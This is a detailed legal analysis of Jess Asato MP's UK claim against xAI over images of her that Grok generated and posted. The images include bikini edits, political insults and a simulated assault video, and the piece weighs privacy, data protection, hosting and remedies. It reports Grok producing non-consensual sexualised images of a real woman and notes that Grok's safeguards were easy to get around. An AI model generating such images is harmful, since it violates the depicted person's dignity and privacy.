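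Satire has to make a point, and it is hard to identify one about AI regulation in an image of Asato in a bikini. Some of the other images do make a point. Those with a swastika or a hammer and sickle portray her as an authoritarian, presumably because she wants tighter rules for chatbots, and the kitchen scene implies that she belongs at home. These insults are crude but recognisably political, and the law protects a good deal of crude political insult. On the descriptions available, these images are also among those with the least private content. The assault video has the most private content and the weakest claim to be political comment. The two stages of the test are therefore likely to favour the same side for most of the images, which makes the balancing exercise easier than it sounds.

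Peykova thinks the balance is "hardly a close call" for sexually explicit deepfakes, since the law does not put one person's sexual gratification above another's dignity. That seems right for the video. The same conclusion would be too hasty for a picture that combined a bikini with a swastika, because a judge would have to decide whether the sexual element was part of the joke or was the real purpose, with the joke as an excuse.

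xAI also has to say whose expression it is defending. If the satire belongs to the users, the company needs some evidence of what they meant, and the threads may show plain lust or spite. If it belongs to xAI, the company is treating the pictures as its own speech. That would be uncomfortable for a defendant that says, in answer to the data protection claim, that it did not determine what users typed.

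### Were the pictures already public?

Users started from public pictures of Asato, including a television interview. xAI could argue that she gave up any privacy in them when she appeared on screen.

The objection that Asato had already shown her face in public is weaker than the argument that the image was obviously fake. She is complaining about the men, the chloroform and the lifted skirt, none of which was in her broadcast interview. Showing your face in public does not mean agreeing to every use of it. In *Bogomolova v Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8 because a local authority's centre had put a photograph of a boy on the cover of a booklet about adoption without his mother's permission. The photograph itself was harmless, but putting it on that cover suggested that he was an orphan.

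English cases on leaked information are less useful to Asato than they look. Press Gazette, the trade magazine for journalists, reports Mr Justice Eady's remark that personal information does not necessarily lose all protection because some readers have already seen it. That helps someone who wants to stop a secret that has reached a few people from spreading further, but Asato's interview was never secret. The remark would help her later if xAI argued that the fakes had spread so widely on X that there was no privacy left to protect.

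### Did xAI use or publish anything?

Even if an image is clearly private, Asato has no claim against xAI unless the company itself misused it. The customer's claim in *Warren* failed because the retailer, which had been hacked, had not itself misused the customer's information. xAI did much more than that retailer. If Asato has described the defence correctly, xAI admits publishing the images, so it would struggle to argue that it did not use them at all.

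xAI has a more promising argument about what it knew. In *Campbell*, Lord Nicholls said the duty falls on someone who receives information that he "knows or ought to know" is private. Probably no one at xAI looked at the images of Asato before Grok posted them. Unlike a newspaper editor, who chooses each picture, xAI had chosen only to run a system that would accept such requests.

Automation has not stopped this kind of claim before. In *Vidal-Hall v Google* (2015), three people sued Google for secretly tracking their activity in Apple's Safari browser to sell targeted advertising. The tracking did not require any employee to read their browsing history. The Court of Appeal held that the claim was arguable and let it go ahead, but the parties settled before trial. Asato can also rely on the words "ought to know". By the time users targeted her, xAI had restricted Grok's image tools on X.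 It therefore ought to have realised that a stranger asking to put an MP in a bikini probably did not have her permission.

xAI says it checked the images that are still online against its terms before leaving them up, so it can hardly claim that after that it didn't know what it was publishing or that Asato objected. But these are also the images that it calls implausible. If the kitchen scene is typical of them, her privacy claim is weakest for the images that xAI can most easily be shown to have known about.

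## Is xAI legally responsible for the personal data in a Grok image?

xAI is probably legally responsible, at least for the personal data in the pictures and the video that its system generated and posted. Data protection law puts the main duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use someone's personal data, and several parties can share that role. xAI chose what Grok would do with users' requests, though it says it did not choose what they typed. The EU's highest court has treated companies with much less influence as controllers. xAI has stronger defences to some of the individual breaches that Asato alleges, particularly those about training.

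For the data protection part of the claim, Asato must show that a picture of her pregnant with quintuplets is her personal data and that xAI, as a controller, broke a rule in using it. She does not have to show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the picture, which is the question that makes the privacy part of the claim so uncertain.

### Is a fake picture personal data?

The UK GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Processing covers almost any use of such data, including collecting, altering, storing and publishing it. The real photographs and television interview that users started from are Asato's personal data because people can recognise her in them.

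The finished fakes are slightly harder, because xAI could argue that a generated body belongs to nobody and so the picture contains no information about anyone. Asato is identifiable, since users chose her so that people would recognise her. The dispute would be over whether the picture is information "relating to" her. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his marked exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The examiner's comments therefore counted as his personal data, although they were only opinions. A sexualised picture of Asato is linked to her in all three ways, because it shows her face, users wanted it to show her, and it affects her.

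A false picture can still be personal data. The UK GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand corrections, which would make little sense if the law didn't cover false information.

The CJEU applied this to a false sexual advertisement in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, less than six weeks before users began asking Grok for images of Asato. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), in August 2018 somebody posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then sided with the company, describing it as a mere host, and a further appeal brought the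 case to the CJEU. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that the judges treated the advertisement as personal data, and its claims about the woman's sex life as sensitive data, whether or not they were true.

The definition of personal data does not depend on whether anybody believes the information, so it doesn't matter that the advertisement was believable and the quintuplets were not. A digital cartoon of a prime minister is therefore personal data too, which sounds excessive. British law deals with this through an exemption for journalism, art and literature, and xAI might try to use it for the more political images of Asato. It would have to show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, which is difficult because its staff probably never saw the images before Grok posted them. It could make the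 argument more easily for images it later reviewed and left up, if it considered the public interest and not just its own terms.

### The rules xAI is accused of breaking

JURIST lists Articles 5, 6, 9, 21 and 25 among the provisions in Asato's particulars of claim. The articles overlap, and she does not need to win on all of them.

Under the general principles in Article 5, a controller must use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and keep them accurate, among other things. Asato's best point is probably fairness, which broadly rules out using people's data in ways that they would not reasonably expect and that harm them without justification. A system that takes a politician's television interview and returns a video of men preparing to rape her is hard to call fair. If xAI collected her pictures from the web without telling her, she can also complain about a lack of transparency.

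A complaint about accuracy is less promising. The Data Protection Act treats data as inaccurate if they are incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact, and xAI says that sensible viewers would not take the remaining images as fact. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, the ICO said that how accurate a model's output needs to be depends on its purpose, so a tool for inventing storylines can make things up. xAI's argument that the pictures are obviously fictitious may therefore succeed against an accuracy complaint, but it does little to answer the complaint about fairness, because a person can use someone's face unfairly without deceiving anyone.

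Article 5 also requires a controller to be able to show that it has followed the principles. This could help Asato a great deal, because her lawyers know little about how Grok works internally. Once she has shown that xAI was a controller of her data, the company has to justify what it did with that data, whereas in the privacy claim she has to prove that xAI misused her information.

Under Article 6, every use of personal data needs a lawful basis, such as consent. Asato says she never consented, so xAI would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests". This basis applies only if the company is pursuing a legitimate purpose, either its own or someone else's, the use is necessary for that purpose, and the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

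xAI has a respectable case that training Grok on Asato's personal data was lawful. The ICO concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was the only lawful basis available for training generative AI on personal data scraped from the web, given how developers then did it. It did not say that this basis would always succeed, and it stressed that people usually don't know a developer is using their data. But Asato is an MP whose photograph is widely available, and including it in an enormous set of training data probably does her little harm by itself. A judge could easily find that the training was lawful but the output was not.

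Generating the images is much harder to justify. xAI could point to its interest in running a popular image tool, or to users' interest in mocking a politician. Either interest might justify the kitchen scene. Neither justifies the assault video, because Asato's interest in not appearing in such a video far outweighs both. The bikini pictures are probably unjustified too, since it is hard to see why mocking her views on AI required undressing her.

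Article 9 gives extra protection to "special category" data, which include information about a person's health, political opinions, sex life or sexual orientation. A company cannot justify using these data by legitimate interests alone; it also needs the person's explicit consent or another narrow exception. If Article 9 covers an image of Asato, xAI would struggle to justify using her data, because she did not give explicit consent.

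Data protection law gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life, health or political opinions, but it is not obvious which images qualify. The video is the strongest candidate, although xAI could argue that a simulated assault reveals nothing about Asato's own sex life. A bikini picture does not really reveal anything about her sex life either, however crude the reason for making it. Oddly, some of the images with the weakest privacy claims could qualify, because pregnancy concerns health, and a swastika or a hammer and sickle attributes political opinions to her. There is an exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, which covers her Labour Party membership but not invented support for fascism.

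Asato would need *Russmedia* or a similar authority for these arguments, because all this information is false. Even then, a picture of quintuplets may be too absurd to "reveal" anything about anybody's health, whereas the Romanian advertisement in *Russmedia* was presented as fact. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) says the ICO has been more relaxed than the CJEU about when an inference counts as special category data. An English judge might take the same approach as the ICO, so Article 9 is a riskier basis than Article 6 for everything except the video.

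Article 21 gives people a right to object when a controller relies on legitimate interests to process their data. Once someone objects on grounds relating to her own situation, the controller must stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. Asato would have to identify when she objected and to whom. Her post of 12 January said that she had not consented, but it was public and not clearly addressed to xAI. Her reports went to X. The lawyer's letters may be better evidence, depending on who received them. xAI knew that she objected by the time she sued in June at the latest, so Article 21 could matter most for the images it left online and for any further use of her pictures. JURIST reports that she also wants xAI to stop training Grok on her data.

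Article 25 requires data protection "by design", which means a controller must build appropriate safeguards into its system, both when deciding how the system will work and while the system is running. Which safeguards are appropriate depends on the available technology, the cost and the risk to people. The ICO lists the creation of manipulated images of real people as high-risk processing that needs appropriate safeguards.

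The evidence about Grok fits Article 25 well. Competing systems refused the requests in Reuters' test, and xAI's own restrictions on X took effect quickly, which suggests that affordable safeguards were available. xAI can reply that Article 25 requires appropriate measures, not perfect ones. But Grok was answering thousands of requests for sexualised images every hour in early January, so that reply is weaker than it would be if Grok had blocked most of them and missed a few.

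### Who decides what happens to the data?

These duties apply to xAI only if it is a controller. The UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act define the term in similar ways, as the High Court noted in *Good Law Project Ltd v Reform UK Party Ltd*. A controller determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of processing. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer, and has fewer duties.

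xAI might therefore cast itself as the users' processor. In its American lawsuit against a user, it calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew. But what a company calls itself does not settle the matter, because the test depends on who in fact makes the decisions. According to JURIST, Asato's lawyers plead that xAI was the controller when it built and trained Grok, when it wrote the system's instructions and when it published the pictures. Some of this needs breaking down. When xAI wrote Grok's system prompt it was not using any data about Asato, so the instructions matter for what they later caused Grok to do with her pictures.

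A judge would look at each operation separately, because a company can be a controller for one and not for another. The table lists the operations in order, from training to the finished post.

| Operation | Who decides the purpose? | Who decides the means? | Likely controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Grok on pictures of her, if xAI did so | xAI | xAI | xAI |
| Fetching a photograph or clip | The user, who wants it altered, and xAI, which wants Grok to answer requests | xAI's software, usually starting from the user's post | xAI and the user |
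| Rewriting the prompt, if Asato is right that Grok did so | Mainly xAI | xAI | xAI, perhaps with the user |
| Generating the image | The user, who picks the person and the scene, and xAI, which runs the service for its own benefit | xAI | xAI and the user |
| Posting it | The user, who asks in public, and xAI, which built Grok to reply in public | xAI, through Grok's account on X's platform | xAI and the user, perhaps also X |
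| Leaving it online | xAI, by its own account of its review | xAI and X | xAI, probably also X |

The user has no real say over the means in any row. Someone who types "put her in a bikini" does not choose the model, the training data or the filters, and cannot tell Grok to show the picture privately first. But the user influences the purpose, and xAI's defence has some force on that point.

xAI most clearly acts alone when it trains Grok, but Asato first has to establish that the training data included pictures of her. Her remark that the company "pulled images from across the internet" does not settle this. If Grok searched for pictures when somebody made a request, xAI's software chose which real photographs of her to use. That gives it a larger role in obtaining them than when a user replies to a picture already in the thread.

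xAI may find it hardest to deny control over leaving the images online. By removing some images and keeping others, it decided what happened to the data, and the users' prompts had no bearing on that decision. However, the images it kept may also be the easiest to justify under Article 6, which would hurt Asato's case.

In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, the ICO thought that a company that develops a model and another that builds a product on it will often be joint controllers, because both influence what happens to the data. xAI both developed Grok and offered it to the public, so it cannot pass the responsibility to another business, except perhaps X.

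### The users' prompts

xAI argues that it did not breach Asato's data protection rights, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts", according to Claims Journal. Taken literally, this is true and does not answer the claim. Asato can accept every word of it and still say that xAI determined what its system did next. The argument becomes useful to xAI only if control over the prompt amounts to control over the whole process.

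The European cases on shared control make that difficult. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook put cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. The company never saw anyone's personal data, but the CJEU held that it was a joint controller with Facebook, because it had given Facebook the opportunity to collect the data by opening the page and could set some of the criteria for the statistics. The judges added that joint controllers do not necessarily have equal responsibility.

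*Fashion ID* (2019) concerned an online clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The CJEU held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

xAI can take something from the limit in *Fashion ID*. It suggests that xAI is not a controller for everything that happened to the pictures, such as a stranger's later decision to save one and post it on another site. But the judges in both cases were asking how little influence a company could have and still be a controller. Nobody doubted that Facebook, which had built and ran the system, was one. xAI's position is closer to Facebook's than to the clothes shop's. If anyone's role resembles that of the company with the fan page, it is that of the user, who set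 Grok to work and chose some of the criteria.

The CJEU answered the point about content more directly in *Google Spain* (2014), the "right to be forgotten" case. A Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about his debts. Google argued that it could not be a controller of information on other people's websites, because it did not know which of it was personal data and had no control over it. The court held that Google was the controller of what its search engine did with the data, because Google decided why and how the search engine operated. The High Court's 2009 ruling that Google had not published its automated search extracts might help xAI against other kinds of claim, but it was about defamation and does not change this.

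These companies also had purposes of their own. A controller does not need a purpose specific to one person, so xAI could still be one even if, as it may argue, it had no particular interest in pictures of Jess Asato. Google was a controller although it had no particular interest in Costeja González's debts. xAI ran Grok to attract users and sell subscriptions, and by the time people began requesting images of Asato, X users had to pay for the image tools. Every request Grok answered served that purpose, whoever was in the picture.

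### What *Russmedia* adds

*Russmedia* is the closest of the European cases to Asato's because it also concerned a stranger's sexual falsehood about a real woman. The judges held that Russmedia and the advertiser who posted the falsehood were joint controllers, even though Russmedia did not write the advertisement, know about it or share the advertiser's aims.

They gave several reasons, which Woods and Lewis Silkin set out. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, not only as a service to the advertiser. Its terms allowed it to copy, distribute, modify and pass on users' content. It also made the advertisements available online, set the parameters for how they spread and let people post anonymously. Lewis Silkin's summary adds that it did not matter whether the company actually influenced an advertisement's content.

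That is very nearly xAI's defence, and it failed for a marketplace that had a stronger case. The marketplace merely displayed the Romanian advertisement, which would have contained the same words and photographs on any other website, whereas xAI's own system generated the images of Asato. If the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, it is hard to see how xAI could avoid being a controller of the data in a picture that it generated and then posted from its own account.

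The judges also said that, before publishing, a marketplace operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, the operator must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must also take security measures to prevent other sites from unlawfully copying such advertisements. *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), gives the ruling in full.

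If the same duty applied to Grok, xAI would have to check whether a sexual image showed a real person before posting it, and refuse to post it unless the user was that person or could prove her consent. This would have stopped the assault video, and perhaps the bikini pictures if a court treated them as sensitive data. Lewis Silkin notes that the duty to check arises where a publisher "knows or ought to know" that such material is likely to appear. xAI clearly knew this by 11 January.

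Lawyers disagree about how far the Russmedia ruling goes. *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025), a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, warns that the ruling can be read broadly or narrowly and that different groups are already doing both. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks that a platform with enough control can be a joint controller of any personal data in users' posts, not just sensitive data. Woods points out that the judgment relied on specific facts, above all the sensitive data, while some of its reasoning could apply to other services. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms* emphasises the rights that Russmedia had reserved over users' content, so xAI's terms for Grok could also matter.

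Most of this disagreement concerns companies that carry other people's posts. It matters more to X than to xAI, because xAI would probably be a controller even on a narrow reading. The distinction between ordinary and sensitive data could still affect how much checking xAI had to do for a plain bikini picture.

### How much *Russmedia* counts in England

*Russmedia* does not bind the High Court. As Woods explains, under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act, British judges may take account of CJEU decisions made after 31 December 2020 but do not have to follow them. *Nowak*, *Google Spain*, *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID* are all older, so a High Court judge still has to follow them on points where British law has not changed. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them.

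This would matter less if *Russmedia* only repeated the older law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig argues in *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* that the ruling combined established principles and introduced no fundamentally new ones. If so, an English judge could reach much the same result without it. But the older cases did not make that result inevitable. The court's Advocate General, who advises it, had looked at the same cases and concluded that the marketplace was not a controller of the personal data in its advertisements.

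Asato can treat *Russmedia* as extra support on the controller question. She needs the older cases to establish only that a company that built and operates a system can be a controller even if somebody else supplies the request. That is a smaller step than holding a classifieds site responsible for an advertisement it never saw. *Russmedia* matters more to her argument that false sexual information counts as special category data, and to the idea that Article 25 can require checks before publication, so xAI has more reason to stress on those points that the ruling is foreign.

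### Could xAI claim to be a host?

The Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002, which put an EU directive into British law and remained in force after Brexit, give online services some protection from liability for what their users post. A service does not have to pay damages for unlawful information that a user provides and the service merely stores, as long as the service did not know about it and acts quickly once it finds out.

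The CJEU refused to let Russmedia use the EU version of the hosting protection to avoid its data protection duties, but a British court might disagree. Woods mentions *CG v Facebook*, in which a man with convictions for sexual offences sued over Facebook pages that identified him. The Northern Irish courts suggested that the protection could apply to data protection claims. The case predates Brexit and does not bind the High Court in London, but xAI's lawyers could cite it against *Russmedia*.

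They would then have the bigger problem of fitting Grok into the rule, which protects information that a user provides. Users provided a sentence and perhaps a photograph, but xAI's system produced the picture. *The hosting defence*, by the law firm RPC, explains that one relevant consideration is whether a service intervenes in "the creation or selection of content". Creating content is an image generator's main function. X, which Asato is not suing, has a better claim to be a host because it stores the posts of millions of people.

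European case law is also moving against xAI. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* describes a later CJEU ruling under which a platform will probably lose the hosting defence if its algorithm determines how and in what order people see content. The ruling arose from disputes about children's access to pornography and drivers avoiding police checks. It does not bind English judges, but RPC thinks a British court might find the reasoning in the pornography case persuasive.

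xAI has a further difficulty with the images still online, because it says it reviewed them and therefore knows what they contain. It could say that it had no reason to think they were unlawful, which is at least arguable for the kitchen scene. Even if the hosting protection applied, it would shield xAI only from paying damages, and a court could still order the company to stop or prevent a breach.

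### The exemption for private use

The UK GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities, so nobody needs a lawful basis to keep a friend's phone number or a family photo album. xAI could perhaps argue that using a chatbot for fun is a similar activity.

The users who targeted Asato on X could hardly rely on the household exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put information about fellow parishioners on her website, including that one had injured her foot. She meant no harm, but the CJEU held that the exemption does not cover publishing personal data on the internet to an unlimited number of people. A user who asks Grok for a picture in a public thread publishes personal data in much the same way.

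A person who makes a picture in the Grok app and shows it to nobody has a better case for the exemption. But it would cover only that person, not xAI, which runs a commercial service. The GDPR's introductory text says the law still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for such private activities. So if a private user were exempt, xAI could be the only party with any data protection duties towards the woman in the picture.

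### Does UK law reach a company in California?

X.AI LLC is an American company based in Palo Alto, California, according to a Dutch court summons drawn up for the online safety foundation Offlimits (2026). The company may well have trained Grok entirely in the United States. In the *Getty* case, the photo agency dropped its copyright claim over training because it lacked evidence that Stability AI had done the training in Britain. Data protection law can apply to activity abroad that copyright law does not cover.

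Under Article 3, the UK GDPR applies to a company with a UK establishment if it uses personal data in the context of that establishment's activities. It can also apply to a company with no UK presence if it uses data about people in the UK in connection with offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there. Grok is available to people in Britain, so offering services is the obvious basis for applying the law to xAI.

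xAI has two possible objections to it. Asato was not using Grok when strangers altered her picture, and Article 3 speaks of offering a service to the people whose data the company uses. But she had an account on X, where xAI offered Grok to her as well as to everyone else. xAI might also say that a request typed by someone in Texas had nothing to do with its British service. Asato's lawyers could answer that Grok posted the result on a platform that people in Britain read, and that xAI ran one service for all of them. Any requests from British users would make the point easier.

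English judges have not required a foreign company to have a large British business before a data protection claim against it can proceed. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a businessman sued an American news website that had a handful of paying subscribers in Britain and the EU. The Court of Appeal let the claim go ahead because he had an arguable case that European data protection law applied to the website. That is a low threshold, but xAI has a much stronger connection to Britain than the website did.

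An important decision on the other route, monitoring, came in October 2025. It concerned Clearview AI, an American company that collects pictures of faces from the public internet and sells a service for identifying people from them. The ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the next year because the company's customers were foreign police forces and government agencies. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal upheld three of the ICO's four grounds on appeal. It held that Clearview's activities related to monitoring people in the UK and that serving foreign agencies did not take them outside the law.

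In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal gave "monitoring" a wide meaning. It can include automatically collecting and storing data that somebody may later use to profile people, and it does not require a person to watch anyone. The tribunal also read "related to" broadly, so the law can cover a company whose processing is related to monitoring by someone else.

Asato can use the tribunal's broad reading of "related to" more easily than its wide definition of monitoring. Grok makes pictures of people, and nothing published about her case suggests that it tracks what they do or builds profiles of them. Including a photograph of her in a training set is not obviously monitoring, even under that definition. But the words "related to" also apply to the offering of services. If they are read as broadly there, they help to connect Grok's training in America with the service xAI offers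 in Britain. Without that connection, the law might cover the pictures but not the training.

xAI does not seem to have contested the High Court's jurisdiction. Reuters' account of the defence, in Claims Journal, mentions no such challenge. A foreign defendant who wants to argue that an English court should not hear a case normally has to apply soon after acknowledging the claim, before filing a defence. If it does not, the rules treat it as having accepted the court's jurisdiction. A full defence in October therefore suggests that xAI is prepared to fight the case in London. It could still argue that Article 3 does not cover some of its activities, because that concerns the reach of the statute and not the power of the court. Training would be the natural place to try.

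## Could the court order xAI to stop Grok making images of her?

The court could order xAI to stop if Asato first proves that the company infringed her data protection rights. A judge could then use section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018 to order xAI to take specified steps. The order would probably be narrower and more detailed than the "effective and permanent technical measures" she has asked for, because every filter lets some images through and xAI would need to know exactly what it had to do. xAI says she is not entitled to the order. The High Court could punish the company for disobeying, but American courts probably wouldn't help her enforce the order.

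### What Asato wants xAI to do

JURIST reports that Asato wants a compliance order that would make xAI delete every copy of the images, adopt technical measures to prevent Grok from generating images of her, and stop training Grok on her data.

Reports differ on which images the order would cover. JURIST's summary includes any image of her, Claims Journal refers to manipulated images, and several headlines mention only sexualised ones. A ban on sexualised images would still allow the picture of Asato pregnant in a kitchen. A ban on manipulated images would stop that picture, but it would also stop someone from using Grok to brighten the background of a constituency photograph. A ban on all images would prevent her staff from using Grok to make a leaflet with her picture, unless the judge made an exception for images she had agreed to. "Manipulated" is the most likely reading, because Reuters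 used the word in both July and November.

On any of these readings, the order would protect only Asato. Other women would have to bring their own claims, although xAI might find it simpler to change Grok for everyone than to write special rules for one MP.

xAI also cannot delete "every copy". It can delete files on its own servers and posts from Grok's account, but not pictures that strangers have saved. X holds copies too but is not a defendant. A judge could tell xAI to ask X to remove them, which should be easy because both have the same owner. Both sides must keep evidence until the case ends, so the lawyers would probably hold a sealed set of the images until then.

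### Was the request new in July?

Asato probably didn't amend her legal action to seek the order, although PYMNTS wrote that she had "amended" it. An amendment would change a document already on the court's file, and JURIST's account of the particulars doesn't suggest that she did this. In June, Slaughter and May had already given preventive measures as an example of what the order might require, so the particulars seem only to have added detail.

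She is asking for final relief, which a judge grants after deciding the case. Section 167 largely requires this, because the judge must find an infringement before making an order. Her solicitor, Ravi Naik, said the remedy includes an order to bring Grok's systems into compliance "if xAI refuses to do so", according to GDN Online.

To get protection sooner, Asato would have to apply for an interim injunction, a temporary order that lasts until trial. No report mentions such an application. Because the injunction would restrict expression, she would normally have to show that she was likely to win at trial. She would also have to explain why she had waited so long after January.

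xAI had this problem itself in Minnesota, where it sued to overturn a state law against AI nudification. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. That delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). English judges also tend to doubt the urgency of a claim that arrives late.

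### What section 167 allows

Under section 167, if the court is satisfied that the claimant's data protection rights have been infringed, it may order the controller, or a processor acting for the controller, to take or refrain from specified steps. The court can make the order only to secure compliance with data protection law, and it can set a deadline.

If Asato won only on privacy, she could not use section 167, but she could still ask the High Court for an injunction under its general power, which it often uses in privacy cases to stop further publication. An injunction against publishing private images would be a less natural way to tell xAI how to train a model.

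The wording of section 167 helps her in one respect, because Parliament expressly provided for orders to refrain from doing something. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), the CJEU held that the EU's GDPR does not itself give people a right to a court order against future unlawful use of their data, although national law may provide one. In that case, a bank employee had sent a job applicant's salary details to the wrong person, and the applicant wanted to stop it happening again.

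The word "may" means the judge can choose whether to make an order. In *NT1 & NT2 v Google* (2018), decided under the previous Data Protection Act, the High Court ordered Google to remove links about a businessman's old criminal conviction from searches for his name. It refused to make an order for another businessman, whose conviction was more serious. The judge refused the first man damages because Google had taken reasonable care. Asato could likewise get an order to stop future images even if she recovered little money.

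Claims Journal does not report why xAI says Asato is not entitled to the order, but the company will probably argue that the danger has passed. It restricted Grok in January, and it may ask her for evidence that anybody has used Grok against her since then. She can answer that reporters found the restrictions easy to get around, and that xAI has kept some of the January images online. xAI could also offer the court an undertaking, a formal promise that a judge can enforce like an order. Many disputes over injunctions end this way, and xAI would avoid a ruling on how it must build Grok.

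A harder objection is that the order could be too broad. A judge can use section 167 only to secure compliance with the law, and some manipulated pictures of a politician are lawful. If the kitchen scene is one of them, an order against every manipulated image would exceed that power. Asato's best answer is her right to object under Article 21, which could support a wider ban than one on sexualised images. But the Human Rights Act requires the judge to have particular regard to freedom of expression, and a total ban would stop people using Grok to make ordinary political cartoons of an MP.

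### A required result or a list of steps?

English judges are reluctant to order a defendant to do something without specifying what it must do. The leading case is *Redland Bricks v Morris* (1970). A brick company's digging had caused landslips on a neighbouring market garden, and a judge ordered it to "take all necessary steps" to restore support to the land. The House of Lords cancelled that part of the order because the company could not tell from it what work to do, and the work might have cost far more than the land was worth.

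"Effective and permanent technical measures" has much the same weakness. Engineers could disagree about whether a filter that stops 99% of requests is effective. "Permanent" is even harder to satisfy, because xAI regularly replaces its models and a measure that works on one may not work on the next.

In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1998), the House of Lords refused to make the Safeway chain keep an unprofitable supermarket open. It distinguished between orders to achieve a result, which a judge can check once the work is finished, and orders to carry on an activity, which could require repeated hearings about how a business is run. An order to delete a set of files would require a result, but an order to keep Grok from ever depicting Asato would be closer to requiring an activity.

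The wording of section 167 also suggests that the order should list steps, since it refers to steps "specified in the order". A plain prohibition, such as "do not publish a sexualised image of the claimant", might still qualify as an order to refrain. xAI would understand that prohibition but could not guarantee that it would comply. A list of filters would be easier to follow, but it could become out of date, and xAI could install every filter on it and still publish another video of Asato.

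A case about film piracy offers a way to combine them. In *Twentieth Century Fox v BT* (2011), the High Court ordered the internet provider BT to block a website called Newzbin2. The judge specified the kind of blocking BT had to use and said its existing system, Cleanfeed, would be good enough. He thought the order worthwhile even though he accepted that some customers would still reach the site. A judge in Asato's case could name the safeguards, set the standard of performance for compliance, and let either side return to court if the technology changed. Her lawyers would need more information about Grok to draft such an order, and xAI should have to disclose some of it before trial.

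Max Mosley, the former head of Formula One's governing body, sought a similar order against Google to remove pictures of himself at a sex party from its search results. In *Mosley v Google* (2015), the High Court let his claim go ahead, noting that Google had the technology to block individual images without disproportionate effort or expense. The parties settled before trial, so the court never decided whether to grant the order. Asato's request is harder to fulfil because she also wants xAI to prevent images that don't exist yet, while Mosley wanted Google to block existing pictures.

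### Could xAI protect one person's likeness?

When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* said that public figures could opt out of being depicted. This is very close to what Asato wants. The addendum shows that a large developer considered it practical to protect individuals, though it doesn't show how reliably the protection worked.

The easiest measure would be to refuse any image request containing Asato's name. This would take very little computing power, and her surname is rare enough in Britain that few other people would notice. It would stop requests to draw her from scratch but miss much of the abuse she is suing over, because the January trend mostly involved people replying to photographs with requests like "put her in a bikini", which don't name anyone.

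At the other extreme, xAI could refuse to edit photographs of any real person. Grok would only have to detect that a picture contained a person, not identify them. OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs showing people when it launched its Sora 2 video app in September 2025. The rule would not cover pictures that Grok generates without a starting photograph, and detection software sometimes misses people. xAI would also lose a popular feature, because users could no longer remove a stranger from a holiday picture or restore an old portrait of their grandparents. A judge would hesitate to impose that on every user to protect one claimant.

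A ban on sexualised edits of real people would be much less burdensome, and xAI says it has already introduced something similar in Minnesota. The state's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bans companies from offering tools that add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of identifiable people. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI says it disabled nudification for users there, added state-specific restrictions and moderated over 10% more image-editing prompts from them. The article does not give the starting level, so it is unclear how many harmless requests Grok also refused.

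These statements are useful to Asato because xAI made them while complaining about the burden of the law, so it had little reason to make compliance sound easy. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cited xAI's declaration that it could deactivate the image-editing feature selectively in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The office, which was arguing against xAI, called any financial harm "minimal and unsubstantiated". xAI said it could lose money and users because of the changes, but the judge found that it had not shown such losses were likely soon.

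The Minnesota ban would not have covered everything in Asato's claim. It applies only to images that show intimate parts not visible in the original picture, so it would not have covered the kitchen scene, and probably not the chloroform video, which contains no nudity.

### Recognising her face

Grok would have to recognise Asato's face to identify her without relying on her name. Face-matching software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, known as a template, and reports a match if it is close enough to a stored template. xAI could run this check on both the photograph a user wants to edit and the finished image.

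In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best face-recognition algorithms match more than 99% of good-quality portraits. They do worse when a face is small, blurred, partly covered or turned away, and an AI-generated picture may distort the features they rely on. They might fail to match a drawing of Asato that her constituents would easily recognise.

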